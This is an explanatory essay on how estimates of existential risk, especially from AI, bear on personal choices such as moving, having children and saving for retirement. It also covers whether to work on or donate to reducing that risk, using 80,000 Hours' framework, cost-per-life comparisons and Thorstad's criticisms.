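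Both sides recognized that the risk would change over time. Scoblic expected conventional fighting between Russia and NATO to come before any nuclear exchange, so a Londoner could reasonably wait for that and then leave. In October 2022, Samotsvety advised people to leave if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasters thought at the time that a reader who stayed might lose anywhere from 2 to 300 hours over the next one to three months, and they corrected their estimates a day after publishing them because they had combined the forecasts incorrectly. Because the range was so wide, a clear signal to leave was more useful than a best guess of the hours lost.

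This approach works less well for AI. A nuclear weapon destroys a particular place and usually follows a visible crisis. An AI capable of killing everyone would probably kill people in the countryside too, and might do so without warning. Suppose the risk is 25% by 2100 and moving to a remote area would reduce it by a hundredth. The move would save 39 micromorts a year, worth about 17 hours of life to someone with 50 years left. At about one micromort for every 370 kilometres of driving, a new 40-kilometre drive to work would cancel the benefit.

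Moving makes more sense as protection against disasters that most people would survive, such as a long power failure or a limited nuclear war. Even then, a person would need to know how much safer the new place was, and an estimate of total existential risk doesn't show that.

### Having children

A risk estimate can be used to calculate the chance that no existential catastrophe happens in a child's first 18 years. If the hazard rate is constant, that chance is 99.98% if the risk is 0.1% by 2100, 93% if it is 25% by 2100, 87% if it is 10% by 2040, and 41% if it is 50% by 2040. For most of history, a large share of children died before they grew up, and people still had children. That shows that parents and children can have worthwhile lives despite great danger, though most of those parents had little control over whether they had children.

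The blogger thezvi argues in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that people should still have children. He thinks that a child makes the world better even if the world then ends, and that he would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all". On this view, ten happy years are still good if a catastrophe follows. He also thinks children give their parents hope and something to protect.

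The opposing argument is that having a child exposes a real person to a danger they never agreed to, while not having one deprives nobody, because no child exists to miss the happy years. The danger may include living through a collapse or under a permanent dictatorship, as well as sudden death, and some people think a small chance of terrible suffering outweighs a large chance of an ordinary life. Defenders of having children can reply that every child faces some risk of terrible suffering, so the argument would rule out having children even in safe times.

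Two people who agree that the risk is 25% can still disagree about whether to have a child. They can't use a probability to decide whether a short, happy life is better than none, whether parents can accept a risk on a child's behalf, or how much the parents' own wish for a family should count. A couple who believe that any happy life is worth starting might have a child even at a risk of 50%, while a couple who object to imposing serious danger on anyone might refuse at 5%.

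The numbers are more useful for judging particular reasons for having children. People who mainly want to raise a small child could have most of what they want within a few years. Hopes of knowing one's children as adults or having grandchildren depend much more on the next 50 years. If the risk of catastrophe is 25% by 2100, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 82%. If the risk is 10% by 2040 and continues at the same rate, that chance is 69%.

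Estimates can also help a couple decide when to have a child. If the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is 25%, the chance of one during a five-year delay is about 2%. For a woman in her mid-thirties, the decline in fertility over those years is a much bigger reason not to wait. Because having a child is irreversible, a couple might still want to wait to learn whether AI is becoming safer. But they would have to decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds, or they could go on waiting until it was too late to have a child.

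### Planning for an ordinary future

Some people who expect AI to transform society within a few years still pay into pensions and book events a year ahead. They reason that if AI makes everybody rich or kills everybody, their savings won't matter much. Their choices matter most if AI turns out to be no more disruptive than the internet, so they plan for that.

This reasoning works well for choices that require no sacrifice now, such as which of two equally good pension funds to use. It is incomplete when a plan does require one. Money spent on a trip this year gives pleasure even if the world ends later, but money saved for old age helps only if the saver survives. Someone who plans as if an ordinary future were certain will therefore save a little too much. At a risk of 25% by 2100, though, the correction in the saving table is less than one and a half percentage points of income, which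 is smaller than most people's uncertainty about their future wages.

The advice from thezvi is similar but relies more on psychology. He thinks AI would very likely destroy everything of value if people built human-level systems soon, yet he still recommends saving for retirement and avoiding large debts other than a mortgage. In his view, people quickly tire of living as if there were no tomorrow, and they become anxious when unprepared for an ordinary future. He would bring forward a few important experiences but not reorganise a whole life around them. He gives little evidence for these claims beyond his own observations, and admits that people differ.

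He also recalls that employees of RAND, who planned for nuclear war, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough. Nuclear war never came, but that alone doesn't prove they were foolish, because they may have been right about the danger and lucky. The case does show that people who plan only for an early death can reach old age without retirement savings.

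The same applies to AI researchers who have stopped saving. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at 50% by 2040 has a reason to save much less. But cutting their saving rate from 15% to 3.8% would leave them with about a quarter of the retirement savings if the world survives, while continuing to save 15% would mean they had missed the chance to spend about 13% more each year if it ends. Someone unsure of their forecast should probably stay closer to 15%. They should also consider how they reached that forecast, since thezvi warns that members of a close social circle can talk one another into certainty.

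Keeping options open, as people often recommend, can cost money. In the United States, the usual penalty for withdrawing from a retirement account early is 10%, plus any income tax due. If an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar a worker contributes, a worker who withdraws early still has $1.35 before tax for each dollar they put in, even after the penalty. Refusing the employer's money to stay flexible would therefore be a mistake at almost any level of existential risk.

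A pension that the owner can't open before retirement is different, because the owner must survive to spend it. If the pension adds 20% to each contribution, a locked dollar becomes $1.20. It breaks even with a dollar the owner can spend at any time when the chance of surviving to retirement is 1 ÷ 1.20, or about 83%. If the risk of catastrophe is 25% by 2100, the chance of surviving 30 years is 89%, so the pension is the better choice. If the risk is 10% by 2040, the chance of surviving 30 years is 80%, and the accessible dollar is slightly better, provided the owner would see the catastrophe coming in time to spend it. If there would be no warning, the owner would lose both dollars, and the pension would be better at any level of risk.

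## Can the frameworks tell a person whether to work on, or give to, reducing the risk?

Someone deciding whether to give money or devote a career to reducing existential risk needs to know how much their contribution would reduce it. If AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, a donation would be wasted if nothing a donor could fund would change that chance, while a 0.1% risk could be well worth a donation if a little money would halve it.

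There is a framework for this decision, and it shows what the answer depends on. But the most important input, how much extra work or money would reduce the risk, is largely guesswork.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the framework that people most often use to choose between problems. A numerical version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit organisation that gives career advice. It breaks the good that one more person can do into three factors:

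- scale: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem
- tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability: what share of the problem people would solve by doubling the effort
- neglectedness: how much one more person adds to the effort, as a proportion of what others already do

Multiplied together, they give the good done per extra person, because the middle terms cancel:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

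Suppose that 3,000 people work on preventing extinction from AI, that complete success would remove a 3% risk, and that doubling the workforce would remove a tenth of it. One extra career would then cut the risk by:

0.03 × 0.10 × (1 ÷ 3,000) = 1 in a million

Among 8.2 billion people, that is 8,200 lives on average. The 3% is the median AI expert's estimate from the 2022 tournament. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the career would save about 1,000 lives. With the 3% estimate, but assuming that doubling the workforce would solve only 0.1% of the problem instead of 10%, it would save 82. Uncertainty about tractability can easily change the answer a hundredfold, compared with eightfold for the dispute over the size of the risk.

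80,000 Hours says tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because scoring it requires predicting the future. It scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much good, then adds the scores. If two problems' totals differ by four points or more, a factor of at least 100, it is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is better to work on. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

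How a problem is defined can also affect its score. "Malaria" looks better than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, someone could make AI safety look better or worse by choosing which research to count.

### Should more people work on AI?

80,000 Hours announced in April 2025 that it would concentrate on AI. It thought this was probably the best way to help people do good through their careers (80,000 Hours, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). In its current strategy, it ranks the dangers of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026).

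Qureshi (2026) makes the fullest case in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. The scale is potentially existential. On neglectedness, she estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important risks. A 2025 count found 1,100, but it included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000. On tractability, Qureshi argues that people choose how to design and use AI, so they can influence what happens.

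The evidence for neglectedness is fairly good. The argument about tractability shows that progress is possible, but not how much one more worker would achieve. A small workforce can also be a sign that a problem is hard to solve. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that few people try to prevent the physical causes of ageing partly because many scientists think it would be very hard.

Personal fit can matter as much as the choice of problem. 80,000 Hours adds up to four points for it, because the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. Qureshi says a role that "really suits you" would probably do the most good in expectation, but doesn't think everyone should switch to AI. Career stage matters too. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, 80,000 Hours' co-founder Benjamin Todd described scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to decades with little progress.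 He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date, since a new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official.

The value of taking a job also depends on who would do the work otherwise. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, someone who gave $5,000 a year for 40 years would save about 40 people. The AI career in the example looks about 200 times better, at 8,200 lives. But if the next applicant would have achieved 90% as much, taking the job saves only 820 additional lives, or eight with the lower figure for tractability.

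### What $1,000 might buy

Suppose that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If every dollar has the same effect, $1,000 would cut the risk by one in ten billion. This lowers the donor's own risk of death by 0.0001 micromorts, and saves about 0.8 lives on average among 8.2 billion people. The result changes in proportion to the first assumption:

| Effect of $1 billion on extinction risk | Benefit to the donor from $1,000 | Average lives saved by $1,000 | Cost per life |
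|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.01 micromorts | 82 | $12 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.0001 micromorts | 0.82 | $1,200 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 0.000001 micromorts | 0.0082 | $122,000 |

At $5,000 a life, $1,000 spent on bed nets would save 0.2 lives. Spending it on reducing extinction risk would be about four times better in the middle row, 400 times better in the top row and 24 times worse in the bottom row. The two gifts would do equal good if $1 billion cut the risk by about 0.0024 percentage points. The cost of saving a life through bed nets may have changed since 2021, but it is far less uncertain than the effect of $1 billion on extinction risk.

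The middle row is based on a proposed fund's target, not a measured result. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay posted online, describes the fund, which would aim to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for between $100 million and $1 billion. A reader pointed out that the first billion dollars would pay for the best opportunities, and guessed that later donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less. If they achieved ten times less than in the middle row, the cost would rise to about $12,000 a life, and bed nets would be the better choice.

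Donors can hardly ever justify such a gift by the safety it buys them. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a micromort is worth $10, so the donor in the middle row gets a tenth of a cent of safety for $1,000. Even in the top row, the benefit is ten cents. Including 20 friends and relatives whom the donor values equally would raise that to about two dollars. For the gift to pay for itself in personal safety, $1,000 would have to reduce the donor's risk by 100 micromorts. At that rate, $10 million would eliminate a 100% risk of extinction.

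Governments act for millions of people at once, so Shulman and Thornley could justify large public programmes by the interests of citizens now alive. An individual donor needs to care about strangers for the same argument to apply.

### Does the case depend on future generations?

Gregory Lewis, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated the value of reducing extinction risk for somebody who counts only people already alive. He assumed a 1% risk over the century, spread evenly, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would reduce it to 0.99%. There were then 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would cost 247 billion years of life. One year of the programme would save roughly:

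0.0001 × 0.01 × 247 billion = 247,000 years of life

That is about $4,000 for each year of life. Lewis used ranges for the inputs, and his model gave a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is probably higher than $4,000 because the cost per year is very high when the programme achieves little.

Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life, so Lewis's mean is roughly 90 times higher. Lewis accepted that reducing extinction risk was unlikely to be the best option for someone who counts only existing people, but he thought it still compared well with extra health spending in rich countries. He also regarded his inputs as cautious. If the risk were ten times higher and the programme ten times more effective, the cost would fall to about $92, close to Thorstad's figure.

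*Prioritizing x-risks* reaches a much lower cost for AI, also counting only people now alive. It starts from a 10% risk and an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year could reduce that risk by a hundredth of its value. Assuming that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, the cost per life is:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375

Lewis's mean is about $300,000 per life, 800 times the essay's figure. Most of the gap arises because the essay assumes a risk ten times higher and a cost about 33 times lower for the same proportional reduction. A reader added that the essay's method overstates the benefit to people now alive, since many will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Lewis largely avoided this problem by calculating the benefit for a single year.

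### Thorstad's criticism of the larger sums

Counting future people can make the benefit enormous. Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point would save:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives on average

Thorstad argues that this sum makes it hard to see how much people would have to achieve. Humanity would need to survive ten million centuries, and to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so, it would have to keep the risk of extinction to about 2 in a million per century. Yet many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A donor today may be able to reduce the risk this century, but has little control over the millions of centuries that follow.

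His second criticism is that these sums leave out background risk. If people prevent one catastrophe, another may still kill them later. With a constant risk *r* per century, surviving the present century gives humanity an expected total of 1/*r* centuries, including this one. Applied to the $1,000 donation from the middle row, with ten billion lives per century, this gives:

| Future after this century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Average lives saved by $1,000 |
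|---|---|---|
| A million years with no further risk | 100 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 100 |
| 20% risk per century | 50 billion | 5 |

Someone who thinks existential risk is high might have less reason to reduce it, because the future they are protecting is probably short. The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, reducing the risk now regains most of its value. Such a fall is possible, for example if people learn to control advanced AI, but Thorstad thinks the claim needs much more support than it usually gets.

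He applies the correction to a hypothetical $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from biological catastrophes by a hundredth of its value. One published estimate put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. If the programme works only in the present century and the background risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. If the background risk is 1%, the cost is between $3,000 and $150,000.

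Thorstad's third criticism is that Bostrom's sum assumes a large population for as long as humanity survives, although birth rates are falling in most of the world. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman. On that projection, our $1,000 donor would save two or three future lives as well as 0.8 present ones. Predictions of birth rates over many centuries are very uncertain, as Thorstad acknowledges, but so is the assumption that the population will stay near ten billion.

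These corrections greatly weaken the claim that reducing existential risk is millions of times better than other charity, but they don't show that bed nets are better. Even with a 20% background risk, the donor in our example saves five lives for $1,000, compared with 0.2 through bed nets. If $1 billion achieved a hundred times less than we assumed, the five would become 0.05, and bed nets would save more. But if the background risk were also 1% instead of 20%, the donor would still save one life and should still give to reducing extinction risk. The corrections also make little difference to someone who counts only people alive today.

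### May a donor ignore one in ten billion?

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon argued that people may treat any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, the chance of which he put at about 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a similar rule in 2019. Such a rule protects people from absurd demands. Without it, someone who multiplies the number of lives by the probability of saving them would hand their wallet to a stranger who promised to save a quadrillion lives in return, even if the promise had only a tiny chance of being true.

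By Buffon's rule, the donor should ignore a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction. Someone considering the career in the earlier example should also ignore its 1 in a million chance.

But the rule has strange results when many people act. A million donors who each gave $1,000 would together cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, yet each could call their own share negligible and refuse to give. The rule also gives poor advice about repeated risks. Driving carries a risk of one micromort per 370 kilometres, so no ordinary car journey comes near a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and a driver following Buffon would never have a reason to wear a seat belt for their own survival.

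Defenders can answer that people should apply the rule to a whole pattern of behaviour, such as a lifetime of driving. That solves the seat belt problem, but then the donor can count the gift as part of what a million people do together. The threshold is also hard to justify. Monton's is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and the $1,000 gift's chance of making a difference is far higher than that. Ignoring small chances is a reasonable response to the stranger, whose story has almost no evidence behind it, but it is a less convincing reason to dismiss a small contribution to reducing a danger that many experts take seriously.

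80,000 Hours considers expected value an important guide but doesn't take the calculations literally, and it avoids breaking ordinary moral rules to maximise expected value.

### Helping or making things worse

A contribution this small is also hard to tell from a harmful one. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped develop a way of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes AI more likely to do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted more money to the race to improve them. In the discussion below *Prioritizing x-risks*, its author wrote that it was unclear whether past efforts on AI risk, apart from work to build up the field, had done more good than harm.

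Suppose the donor in the middle row thinks there is a 60% chance that a project will reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and a 40% chance that it will raise the risk by the same amount. The average benefit is:

(0.60 × 0.82) − (0.40 × 0.82) ≈ 0.16 lives

This is slightly worse than the 0.2 lives from bed nets. The project would be the better choice only if the donor were at least 62% confident that it helps, and below 50% it would do harm on average.

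Thorstad connects this to a wider problem that philosophers call cluelessness. For example, a driver might accidentally kill someone who would have founded a world government, and nobody can tell whether the death would make the distant future better or worse. Some people hoped that reducing existential risk would avoid the problem, since survival seems good whatever happens next. Thorstad replies that if researchers have already overlooked three important factors, they have probably overlooked others.

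Bed nets also have unpredictable long-term effects, since a child who survives malaria might grow up to prevent or start a war. But researchers can measure how many children the nets save, so a donor who cares mainly about people alive today can be fairly confident of doing good. Researchers have no comparable measurement for AI safety.

Some projects are easier to judge than others. Better protective equipment is unlikely to make a pandemic more probable, but research that makes AI more obedient may also make it more profitable, which could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Before giving money or accepting a job, a person can ask how the work might have that effect, and whether it would still be useful if it did. Someone who can't tell whether a project is more likely to help than to harm has no reason to support it for the sake of reducing existential risk, however large that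 risk is.
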